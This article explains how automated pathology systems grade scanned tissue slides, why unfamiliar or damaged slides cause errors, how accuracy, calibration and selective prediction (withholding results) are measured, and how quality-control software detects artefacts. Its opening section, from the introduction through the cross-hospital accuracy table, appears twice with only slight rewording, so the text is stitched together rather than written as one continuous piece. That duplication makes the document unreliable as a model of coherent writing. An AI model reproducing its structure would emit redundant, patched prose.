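# Automated pathology results: measuring their reliability and withholding predictions on anomalous slides

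## How a slide becomes an automated result, and why unfamiliar slides cause errors

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Hospitals increasingly scan these slides, and the field of computational pathology builds software that can read the scans and propose a diagnosis or a cancer grade. Its models learn from slides that pathologists have already diagnosed, so evidence of their accuracy holds for in-scope slides, which have the tissue, preparation and range of diseases for which the developers built and tested the model. Laboratories also produce anomalous slides (often called "out-of-distribution" in papers), which differ from the training data in a way that may make the result invalid. Most models return a diagnosis for those too, in the same format and often with the same stated confidence.

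One response is withholding, or abstention, in which the system gives no automated result for a doubtful case and passes it to a pathologist. Machine-learning researchers call the general scheme selective prediction. The system compares a score for each case with a threshold to decide whether to answer or withhold. How well this works depends on how well the score identifies the cases the system would have gotten wrong.

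### From tissue to printed grade

When a man's doctor suspects prostate cancer, a urologist can remove several thin cores of tissue with a needle, which a laboratory then makes into a slide. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps and the damage each can do. Technicians first fix the cores in a formaldehyde solution, which links the proteins together and stops decay. Too little fixation distorts the cells. They then dehydrate the tissue, fill it with paraffin wax and set it in a block. With a microtome, they cut sections 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick, which can fold as they are moved onto the glass. Because unstained tissue is almost transparent, the technicians dye it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The exact shades vary between laboratories and even within one. Finally,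 the technicians add a thin coverslip, which sometimes traps an air bubble.

The scanner then photographs the whole slide. The resulting whole-slide image can measure more than 100,000 pixels on each side and take up over 10 gigabytes. A fold in the tissue can leave part of the image out of focus. A pathologist who finds a fold or a bubble can usually request a new section from the same block, but software typically can't. For this reason, Dammak and colleagues describe such defects as a minor nuisance in the laboratory but a hard failure point for a model.

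An image of that size is too large for most models to process whole. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that share a design. One network finds the tissue on the slide, and the software cuts that area into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, each about a quarter of a millimetre across. Another network, the encoder, turns each tile into a list of numbers called features. The encoder can be specific to prostate tissue, or it can be a pathology foundation model, a large model pretrained on many slides so that others could reuse its features.

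Pooling comes next. The model computes a weight $a_i$ for each tile, with all the weights adding up to one, and averages the tile features $h_i$ accordingly:

$$z = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, so a few tiles of cancer can count for more than hundreds of tiles of healthy gland. Training needs only one label per slide, so nobody has to outline the tumour. The last layers turn $z$ into scores for the possible Gleason patterns, the growth patterns pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. The software converts the highest-scoring primary and secondary patterns into a Gleason score and an ISUP grade from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. A pathologist would see that grade on the screen. The software produced a result for all 339 slides in the study.

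### Why a model must choose

A model with a fixed list of diagnoses has to assign one of them even to different anatomy or to a disease it never met in training, as Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, point out. They illustrate the setting with a model that sorts lung cancers into two types, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The arithmetic behind its confidence is short. The last layer produces a raw score for each type, $f_A$ and $f_S$, and a function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

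$$p_A = \frac{e^{f_A}}{e^{f_A}+e^{f_S}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_A-f_S)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose a typical adenocarcinoma scores 5 for adenocarcinoma and 2 for squamous cell carcinoma. The difference is 3, which gives a 95% probability of adenocarcinoma. Now suppose the slide holds a lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that belongs to neither class, and scores −4 and −7. Both scores are low, as they should be, but the difference is still 3, so the model again reports adenocarcinoma at 95%.

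One alternative gives each class its own yes-or-no output. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of anomaly detectors on images of diseased plants, describes this design as a way to remove the competition between classes that can inflate confidence on unknown inputs. With separate outputs, the lymphoma's scores would be about 2% for adenocarcinoma and 0.1% for squamous cell carcinoma, and a simple rule could catch the case because both are low. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the lymphoma will score low on both, since the model never received a lymphoma labeled "neither".

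High confidence on unfamiliar inputs is also suspect for a more general reason. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about networks built from rectified linear units, a very common component that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) inside each. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually stays in one region. In almost every direction, the gap between the top score and the others then keeps growing, so the top probability approaches 100%. Pixel values have a fixed range, however, so no image can lie arbitrarily far away, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A network may therefore be highly confident on a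 slide of unfamiliar tissue, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Either way, a softmax probability compares the listed diagnoses with one another and does not measure how familiar the tissue is.

### Four kinds of anomaly

The most visible kind of anomaly is physical damage, such as a folded section, an air bubble or an out-of-focus scan. In the prostate study, the pathologists noted tissue-processing artefacts on the few slides where the models were badly wrong.

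Wrong tissue is a different problem, because the slide itself may be perfect. For example, a mix-up might send a piece of healthy colon to a prostate model. Kahya and colleagues observe that much early research on anomaly detection in pathology used contrasts like this, which are comparatively easy to detect because the two tissues look so different.

When a laboratory buys a new scanner, or changes its staining protocol and gets a deeper pink, the image changes while the diagnosis stays the same.

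The most worrying kind of unfamiliar slide shows a disease absent from the training data, such as a lymphoma or a metastatic melanoma in a stomach biopsy. The organ is the expected one, the stain is normal and the scan is sharp. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024), which covers rare gastrointestinal diagnoses, reports that classifiers tend to overlook or mislabel such findings.

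A model can still give the right answer on an anomalous slide. A bubble over empty glass doesn't affect the result, for example, and the model may have learned features that remain reliable when the stain varies. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours, a rare and varied group, under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. A model can also give the wrong answer on an in-scope slide because the tumour is on the border between two grades. How unusual a slide is and how likely the model is to be wrong therefore have to be measured separately.

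### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a model reads 100 slides, of which 40 contain cancer and 60 are benign. It detects 36 of the 40 cancers, so its sensitivity is 90%. It correctly labels 54 of the 60 benign slides as benign, so its specificity is also 90%. It makes ten errors in total, missing four cancers and raising six false alarms.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on where the developers set the cut-off for calling a slide cancerous. In the prostate study, the task-specific model missed 5 of 175 slides with cancer (a sensitivity of 97.1%) and raised false alarms on 9 of 164 benign slides (a specificity of 94.5%). The model built on the foundation model Virchow2 missed only 2 slides with cancer but raised 19 false alarms.

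The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the slides, without using a cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer slide scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Suppose three cancer slides score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two benign slides score 0.5 and 0.2. The cancer slide scores higher in five of the six possible cancer-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5.

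A model can have a good AUROC even when its cut-off is useless. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026) describes one chest X-ray model that still ranked images for edema (excess fluid) with an AUROC above 0.82 at a new hospital, but whose sensitivity at the old cut-off fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The scores had shifted, and almost every image with edema now scored below the cut-off.

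When a system can withhold results, two further measures apply: coverage, the share of all cases it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If the system withholds results on 20 of the 100 slides in the earlier example, including six of the ten it would have got wrong, coverage is 80%. Four errors remain among the 80 answers, so selective risk falls from 10% to 5%. The other 14 withheld slides, if they were in scope, are false flags, because the model would have answered them correctly and a pathologist now reads them without an automated result. Whether the reduction in errors justifies this depends on how serious an error is compared with the demand on pathologists' time.

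### Three senses of "reliable"

People call a model reliable when it is accurate on average, when its probabilities match how often it is right, or when it gives some warning of its mistakes. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

Accuracy is how often a model is right. Calibration means that its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Recognising likely errors means that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. A model that assigns 90% to every diagnosis and is right on 90 slides out of 100 is accurate and perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify the ten wrong ones. Another model that assigns 99% to its 90 correct answers and 97% to its ten wrong ones is badly overconfident, but a threshold at 98% would remove every error.

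Selective prediction depends on recognising errors, and published evaluations of accuracy provide little information about this ability. Good performance on in-scope slides also does not show how a model will perform on other slides. The lung model that gave a 95% score on a lymphoma could still be accurate, calibrated and good at detecting its own errors across all the lung carcinomas in the test set.

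### New scanners and new hospitals

The prostate study's results on stored slides are reassuring about the harm caused by a change of equipment. Muhammad Ali and colleagues collected 339 slides from 185 patients at a private hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, and scanned each one on three machines: two high-throughput scanners from Hamamatsu and Leica and a low-cost compact one from Grundium. All three grading models were trained on 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides.

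The researchers measured agreement between scanners with the quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-grade gap counts nine times as much as a one-grade gap. For ISUP grade, the average kappa across pairs of scanners was 0.956 for the task-specific model, 0.929 for Virchow2 and 0.905 for UNI, another foundation model. Most slides kept the same grade on all three scanners, and most of the others changed by one grade. For rough comparison, the kappa among pathologists grading a subset of 59 slides was 0.799.

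These figures show consistency, which doesn't guarantee correctness, because a model that repeats the same mistake on three scans still gets a perfect kappa. The conditions were also favorable. One institute did all the scanning, its staff rescanned slides by hand when the automatic focus failed, and the team cut fresh sections because some old stains had faded. The study isolates the effect of the scanner, which did little harm to these models' results.

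A change of hospital brings more with it, including different fixation, different staining and different patients. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, trained classifiers on features from two foundation models, using data from a single hospital, and tested them at the same hospital and at others. The tasks were to tell apart two types of lung cancer and two types of kidney cancer. Their results in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, were:

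| Task and foundation model | Tiles, same hospital | Tiles, other hospital | Slides, same hospital | Slides, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, UNI | 82.7% | 78.8% | 81.5% | 76.2% |
| Lung, CONCH-v1.5 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| Kidney, UNI | 96.8% | 93.3% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Kidney, CONCH-v1.5 | 93.2% | 86.0% | 97.4% | 93.9% |

On single tiles, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 7.2 points in every comparison. On whole slides, it fell in three of the four comparisons, but UNI's accuracy on kidney cancer rose by almost six points. Each hospital contributed only 12 to 43 slides, so I would put more weight on the tile results.

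## How a slide becomes an automated result, and why unfamiliar slides cause errors

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Hospitals increasingly scan those slides, and computational pathology software can analyze the scans and propose a diagnosis or a cancer grade. The software's models learn from slides that pathologists have already diagnosed, so evidence of their accuracy applies to in-scope slides, meaning those with the tissue, preparation and range of diseases for which the developers built and tested the model. Laboratories also produce anomalous (or "out-of-distribution") slides, which differ from the training data in a way that may make the result invalid. Most models return a diagnosis for those too, in the same format and often with the same stated confidence.

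One response is withholding, or abstention, in which the system gives no automated result for a doubtful case and passes it to a pathologist. Machine-learning researchers call the general scheme selective prediction. The system compares a score for each case with a threshold to decide whether to answer or withhold. How well this works depends on how well the score identifies the cases the system would have gotten wrong.

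### From tissue to printed grade

When a doctor suspects that a man has prostate cancer, a urologist removes several thin cores of tissue with a needle, and the laboratory turns them into a slide. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps and the flaws each can introduce. Technicians first fix the cores in a formaldehyde solution, which links the proteins together and stops decay. Too little fixation distorts the cells. They then dehydrate the tissue, fill it with paraffin wax and set it in a block. With a microtome, they cut sections 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick, which can fold when moved onto the glass. Because unstained tissue is almost transparent, they dye it with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The exact shades vary between laboratories and even within one. Finally,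 they add a thin coverslip, which sometimes traps an air bubble.

The scanner then photographs the whole slide. The resulting whole-slide image can measure more than 100,000 pixels on each side and take up over 10 gigabytes. A fold in the tissue can throw part of the image out of focus. A pathologist who finds a fold or a bubble can usually ask for a fresh section from the same block. Software typically can't, which is why Dammak and colleagues describe a minor nuisance in the laboratory as a hard failure point for a model.

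An image of that size is too large for most models to process whole. Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, tested three models that share a design. One network finds the tissue on the slide, and the software cuts that area into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, each about a quarter of a millimetre across. Another network, the encoder, turns each tile into a list of numbers called features. The encoder can be specific to prostate tissue or a pathology foundation model, a large model that its developers pretrained on many slides so that others could reuse its features.

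Pooling comes next. The model computes a weight $a_i$ for each tile, with all the weights adding up to one, and averages the tile features $h_i$ accordingly:

$$z = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

Training adjusts how the model computes the weights, so a few tiles of cancer can count for more than hundreds of tiles of healthy gland. Training needs only one label per slide, so nobody has to outline the tumour. The last layers turn $z$ into scores for the possible Gleason patterns, the growth patterns by which pathologists grade prostate cancer. The software converts the predicted primary and secondary patterns into a Gleason score and an ISUP grade from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. A pathologist would read that grade on the screen. The software produced a result for all 339 slides in the study.

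### Why a model must choose

A model with a fixed list of diagnoses has to assign one of them even to different anatomy or to a disease absent from its training data, as Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, point out. They illustrate the setting with a model that sorts lung cancers into two types, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The arithmetic behind its confidence is short. The last layer produces a raw score for each type, $f_A$ and $f_S$, and a function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

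$$p_A = \frac{e^{f_A}}{e^{f_A}+e^{f_S}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_A-f_S)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose a typical adenocarcinoma scores 5 for adenocarcinoma and 2 for squamous cell carcinoma. The difference is 3, which gives a 95% probability of adenocarcinoma. Now suppose the slide shows a lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells that belongs to neither class, and scores −4 and −7. Both scores are low, as they should be, but the difference is again 3, so the model again reports adenocarcinoma at 95%.

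One alternative gives each class its own yes-or-no output. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of anomaly detectors on images of diseased plants, describes this design as a way to remove the competition between classes that can inflate confidence on unknown inputs. With separate outputs, the lymphoma's scores would translate into about 2% for adenocarcinoma and 0.1% for squamous cell carcinoma, and a simple rule could catch the case. This works only if the lymphoma scores low on both, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee because the training set held no lymphoma labeled "neither".

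High confidence on unfamiliar inputs is also suspect for a general mathematical reason. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about networks that use rectified linear units, a very common component that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) inside each. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually stays in one region. In almost every direction, the gap between the top score and the others then keeps growing, so the top probability approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and no image can lie arbitrarily far away. A network may still give a high probability to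 a diagnosis on unfamiliar tissue, because a softmax probability compares the listed diagnoses with one another and does not measure how familiar the tissue is.

### Four kinds of anomaly

The most visible kind is physical damage, such as a folded section, an air bubble or an out-of-focus scan. In the prostate study, the pathologists noted tissue-processing artefacts on the few slides where the models made serious errors.

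Wrong tissue is a different problem, because the slide itself may be perfect. For example, a mix-up might send a slide of healthy colon to a prostate model. Kahya and colleagues observe that much early research on anomaly detection in pathology used contrasts like this, which are comparatively easy to detect because the two tissues look so different.

A new scanner or staining protocol alters the image but not the correct diagnosis. For example, a new protocol might stain the tissue a deeper pink.

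The most worrying kind of unfamiliar slide shows a disease absent from the training data, such as a lymphoma or a metastatic melanoma in a stomach biopsy. The organ is the expected one, the stain is normal and the scan is sharp. Classifiers tend to overlook or mislabel such findings, according to *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024), a study of rare gastrointestinal diagnoses.

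A model can still get the right answer on an anomalous slide. A bubble over empty glass doesn't affect the result, and the model may have learned features that don't depend on the exact colour of the stain. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours, a rare and varied group, under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. A model can also get the wrong answer on an in-scope slide because the tumour is on the border between two grades. How anomalous a slide is and how likely the model is to be wrong are therefore different quantities and have to be measured separately.

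### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a model reads 100 slides, of which 40 contain cancer and 60 are benign. It finds 36 of the 40 cancers, so its sensitivity is 90%. It correctly labels 54 of the 60 benign slides as benign, so its specificity is also 90%. Its ten errors are four missed cancers and six false alarms.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on where the developers set the cut-off for calling a slide cancerous. In the prostate study, the task-specific model had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 94.5%, meaning it missed 5 of the 175 slides with cancer and raised false alarms on 9 of the 164 benign ones. The model built on the foundation model Virchow2 missed 2 slides with cancer but raised 19 false alarms.

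The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the slides, independent of any cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer slide scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. If three cancer slides score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two benign slides score 0.5 and 0.2, the cancer slide scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

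A model can have a good AUROC even when its cut-off is useless. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026) reports that one model still ranked chest X-rays for edema (excess fluid) with an AUROC above 0.82 at a new hospital. But its sensitivity at the old cut-off fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, so it missed almost every image with edema.

Evaluating withholding requires two more measures. Coverage is the share of all cases for which the system gives a result, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the system withholds results on 20 of the earlier 100 slides, including six of the ten it would have got wrong, coverage is 80%. Four errors remain among the 80 results, so selective risk falls from 10% to 5%. The model would have been right on the other 14 withheld slides, which a pathologist now reads without an automated result. If those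 14 slides were in scope, they are false flags. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does compared with the value of a pathologist's time.

### Three senses of "reliable"

People call a model reliable when its average accuracy is high, when its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, or when it is less confident on the cases it gets wrong. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

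Accuracy means being right on average. Calibration means that the model's confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Recognising likely errors means that the model tends to assign lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. A model that assigns 90% to every diagnosis and is right on 90 slides out of 100 is accurate and perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to find the ten errors. Suppose another model assigns 99% to its 90 correct answers and 97% to its ten wrong ones. Its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high, but withholding predictions below 98% would remove every error.

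Selective prediction depends on detecting errors, and accuracy is a poor measure of that ability. Good performance on in-scope slides also does not show how a model will perform on other slides. The lung model that gave a 95% score on a lymphoma could still be accurate, calibrated and good at separating right from wrong answers across all the lung carcinomas in its test set.

### New scanners and new hospitals

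The prostate study's results on stored slides are reassuring about how much harm a change of equipment does. Muhammad Ali and colleagues collected 339 slides from 185 patients at a private hospital in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, and scanned each one on two high-throughput scanners, from Hamamatsu and Leica, and a low-cost compact one from Grundium. All three grading models had been trained on 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides.

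The researchers measured agreement between scanners with the quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-grade gap counts nine times as much as a one-grade gap. For ISUP grade, the average kappa across pairs of scanners was 0.956 for the task-specific model, 0.929 for Virchow2 and 0.905 for UNI, another foundation model. Most slides kept the same grade on all three scanners, and most of the others changed by one grade. As a rough comparison, pathologists grading a subset of 59 slides agreed with one another at 0.799.

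These figures show that the models are consistent, not that they are correct, since a model that repeats the same mistake on three scans still gets a perfect kappa. The conditions were also favourable. One institute did all the scanning, its staff rescanned slides by hand when the automatic focus failed, and the team cut fresh sections because older stains had faded. The comparison isolates the effect of the scanner, which was small for these models.

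A change of hospital brings more with it, including different fixation, different staining and different patients. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, trained classifiers on features from two foundation models, using data from a single hospital, and tested them at the same hospital and at others. The tasks were to tell apart two types of lung cancer and two types of kidney cancer. Their results in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, were:

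| Task and foundation model | Tiles, same hospital | Tiles, other hospital | Slides, same hospital | Slides, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, UNI | 82.7% | 78.8% | 81.5% | 76.2% |
| Lung, CONCH-v1.5 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| Kidney, UNI | 96.8% | 93.3% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Kidney, CONCH-v1.5 | 93.2% | 86.0% | 97.4% | 93.9% |

On single tiles, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 7.2 points in every comparison. On whole slides, it fell in three of the four comparisons but rose by almost six points for UNI on kidney cancer. Each hospital contributed only 12 to 43 slides, so the tile results deserve more weight.

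The features themselves are part of the cause. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) showed this with ten foundation models and 2,000 tiles from five medical centres. They gave each tile the cancer type most common among its nearest neighbours, the tiles with the most similar features. When the answer was wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no effect on the features, about one in five would come from the tile's own centre. For the model Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases.

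Newer models still encode which hospital a slide came from. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) could recover the source hospital from the features of all 20 tile models they examined, with a balanced accuracy between 91% and 100%. This becomes a problem when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones, a classifier can learn the local stain shade instead of the tumour. Grisi and colleagues tested this by strengthening the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training data step by step. On prostate biopsies from two centres, four whole-slide models lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance performance over the full range of steps.

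The hospital an image comes from can affect a foundation model's output more than the disease the image shows. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tested whether foundation models could pick the image that matched a reference. On one public collection, they succeeded 63–69% of the time when all the images came from one hospital, but only 18–44% of the time when the correct match came from another.

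Such effects do not always occur. The Erbil hospital was new to the prostate models, but their agreement with pathologists (0.801) still equalled the agreement between pathologists. A plausible reason is that they were trained more broadly, on tens of thousands of slides, compared with a few dozen from one hospital in the experiments by Vardi and colleagues. Staining variation remains a concern, and *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) calls sensitivity to it a major barrier to deployment. The hospital signature also complicates withholding, because it can make every slide from a new hospital look unfamiliar, including the many that the model would grade correctly.

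### The parts of a system that withholds

A system that can withhold predictions adds several parts around the classifier. Before the model runs, a slide check looks for blur, folds and the wrong kind of tissue. An anomaly score then measures how far the slide's features lie from those of the training slides, and is the main way the system might catch a disease absent from training. An uncertainty score measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, and is meant to catch hard in-scope cases, such as a tumour between two grades. A threshold on these scores determines whether the system answers or withholds. Kahya and colleagues follow the usual research convention and set theirs so that 95% of in-scope slides pass, which means that one in 20 in-scope slides is flagged. Flagged cases are deferred, meaning that a pathologist decides them.

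## Checking image quality and tissue type before the model runs

A laboratory can stop a bad slide with little effort by checking it before the diagnostic model runs. It still has the glass and usually the tissue block, so it can often make a better image instead of passing the case to a pathologist. Someone has to decide in advance how much damage is too much, which is harder than it sounds.

### From tissue outline to decision

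The software first separates tissue from empty glass. Simple methods apply a brightness or colour cut-off, while trained networks learn to outline tissue from examples. *Efficient Tissue Detection in Whole-Slide Images Using Classical and Hybrid Methods* (Ceachi, Muresan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 3,322 slides. Its simple method had an average overlap of 0.826 with the reference outlines (1 would be perfect) and took 0.20 seconds per slide. A trained network scored 0.871 and took 2.43 seconds. Cut-offs tend to fail on pale tissue or tissue full of gaps, such as fat and lung. If the software discards such an area as glass, the model cannot detect a tumour there.

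The next steps are to find the faults, measure them and choose a response. Scotto, Patti and colleagues (2026), in *SlideInspect*, describe a system that does all three. A network marks out-of-focus areas, folds and mounting faults, a group that includes bubbles, dust and pen marks. The software then calculates how much of the tissue each fault covers and whether it lies near the tissue's edge. A separate module checks for stain that is too pale or too dark. From these measurements, a classifier recommends one of four actions:

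- no action, if the faults are minor
- a new scan, if the tissue is out of focus
- a new coverslip, if bubbles or dirt obscure the tissue
- a new section from the block, if the tissue has severe folds

The location of faults on a slide matters as well as their area. One slide had many mounting faults, but they all lay beside the tissue, and the system recommended no action. On 97 test slides, its recommendation matched a pathologist's 92.8% of the time.

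If artefacts cover only part of a slide, the software can mask that part and run the model on the rest. Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GrandQC* with two cancer models on regions of benign tissue. Artefacts led the models to report tumour in 7 of 33 bowel regions and 18 of 105 lung regions, and masking removed all of these errors. However, masking also hides the tissue under the artefact, so a "benign" result on a slide with 30% of its tissue masked applies only to the other 70%. Weng and colleagues suggest sending a slide to a pathologist when the masked area is large, since it may conceal an important finding.

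### What the FDA cleared in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Aperio iQC DX, quality-control software from the scanner manufacturer Leica Biosystems (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). The clearance means that the FDA considers the software substantially equivalent to a Leica scanner system already on the market.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the software as an aid for finding five faults: blur, striping, missing or clipped tissue, air bubbles and pen marks. The software is for images from two Leica scanners, of slides stained with H&E or by immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to stain particular proteins. For each fault, the software reports "artifact detected" or "no artifact detected". It also highlights blur and bubbles and draws a box for missing tissue.

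A laboratory worker then accepts or rejects the image. A new scan may fix a digital fault such as blur, but if the problem is a bubble, someone has to correct the glass slide first. Leica Biosystems' *Aperio iQC DX User Guide* (2026) states that the software has no control over the scanner, so it can't start a new scan itself. The pathologist makes the final decision on whether an image is good enough for diagnosis. The FDA's authorisation covers alerts to staff about image quality but not diagnosis, and it does not mention withholding another model's result.

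In tests with the GT 450 DX scanner, sensitivity ranged from 93.2% for air bubbles to 99.7% for striping, and specificity from 92.7% for missing tissue to 99.9% for striping. The lowest sensitivity in any test was 84.2%, for blur on immunohistochemistry slides from the other scanner, the GT 180 DX. Half of the slides in the missing-tissue test had the fault, which is presumably far more than in routine work. If 10 slides in 1,000 had missing tissue, the same error rates would produce nine or ten correct alerts and about 72 false ones.

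### Faults outside the list

The FDA's list of five faults omits folds, foreign tissue and the wrong organ. Detectors with longer lists still assign everything to one of their existing categories, as the lung model did with the lymphoma, so they can mistake an unfamiliar fault for normal tissue or unfamiliar tissue for a fault.

Weng and colleagues found that GrandQC misclassified melanin, the dark pigment in many melanomas, as air bubbles. They added pigmented melanomas to the training set, but the error persisted in some very dark melanomas of the eye. Masking the areas labelled as bubbles would hide the tumour. The researchers suggest ignoring the bubble category in such cases, but this works only if someone already knows that the slide may contain melanoma.

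Unfamiliar faults that pass as normal are harder to study, because a test set usually contains only the faults its makers thought of. For GrandQC's main test, a technician deliberately reproduced known artefacts on 318 slides. A good score on that test is evidence that GrandQC detects those artefacts, but little evidence that it detects others. According to *Equipping computational pathology systems with artifact processing pipelines*, checks at low magnification are also likely to miss artefacts in the areas that matter for diagnosis. A disease absent from training may leave no visible fault, so detecting it depends on the anomaly score.

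### How much damage is too much

In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (November 2026), Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues separated two questions that most software combines, how much of a tile is damaged and what to do about it. They use "policy" to mean the rule for what to do. To answer the first question, they labeled every pixel as tissue, background or artefact in 1,661 regions from 1,194 slides, covering 32 cancer and tissue categories.

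Weng and colleagues estimated that artefacts cover 2–10% of slide area in a public archive. A newer study, which took most of its slides from that archive, found a median artefact share of 22.6% in the regions used for development and medians between 14.5% and 30.8% in three test groups. Part of the difference probably comes from definitions, since the newer study also counts knife marks, pigment left by the fixative and stray tissue. A threshold such as "at most 5% artefact" therefore means little unless it specifies what counts as artefact.

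The researchers trained a network to reproduce these labels and scored it with the Dice coefficient. For the software's outline $A$ and the human outline $B$, this is

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the network's outline and the human one each cover 100 pixels and share 45, the overlap score is 0.45. On the test groups, the network scored between 0.413 and 0.456 for artefacts, which is poor. GrandQC scored lower, but its developers built it for different categories and a lower resolution. Deciding whether to keep a tile, however, requires only a rough estimate of how much of it is damaged. Under a rule that kept tiles with at most 1% artefact and at least 50% tissue, the network's labels and the human ones led to the same decision for 88.8% to 93.9% of tiles.

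**The pathologist's audit.** A pathologist from another institution then judged 100 small image crops without seeing the labels or the software's output. The pathologist and the labels agreed on whether an artefact was present in all 100. On whether a crop was usable, the pathologist accepted 43, rejected 45 and was uncertain about 12. The researchers compared the 88 definite answers with the same rule:

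| Source of the artefact and tissue shares | Usable crops kept | Unusable crops rejected | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 21 of 43 | 44 of 45 | 73.9% |
| Software | 25 of 43 | 40 of 45 | 73.9% |

The totals are identical, but the errors differ. With human labels, the rule rejected half of the usable crops and let through almost no bad ones. With the software's estimates, it kept four more usable crops and four more bad ones.

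Raising the limit to 10% would have admitted 21 of the 22 usable crops that the rule rejected when it used human labels, but also 20 crops that the pathologist had rejected or was unsure about. All 41 were between 5% and 10% artefact. The share of damage alone can't separate the two groups, presumably because it matters what the damage covers. The audit also can't show whether 1% is a better limit than 4%, because it included no crops with some artefact but less than about 5%. It relied on one pathologist, and a crop that is usable for a person may still mislead a model.

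The researchers also tested how the policy for choosing tiles affects models that detect cancer. The first experiment used 244 lymph-node slides, 110 of them with metastatic breast cancer, and gave the model 4,000 tiles from each. The AUROC was 0.758 when tiles were chosen at random from the whole slide, including empty glass. Excluding tiles that were more than half background raised it to 0.839. Excluding tiles with more than 10% or 20% artefact made no clear difference, but a limit of 0.1% lowered the AUROC by 0.047.

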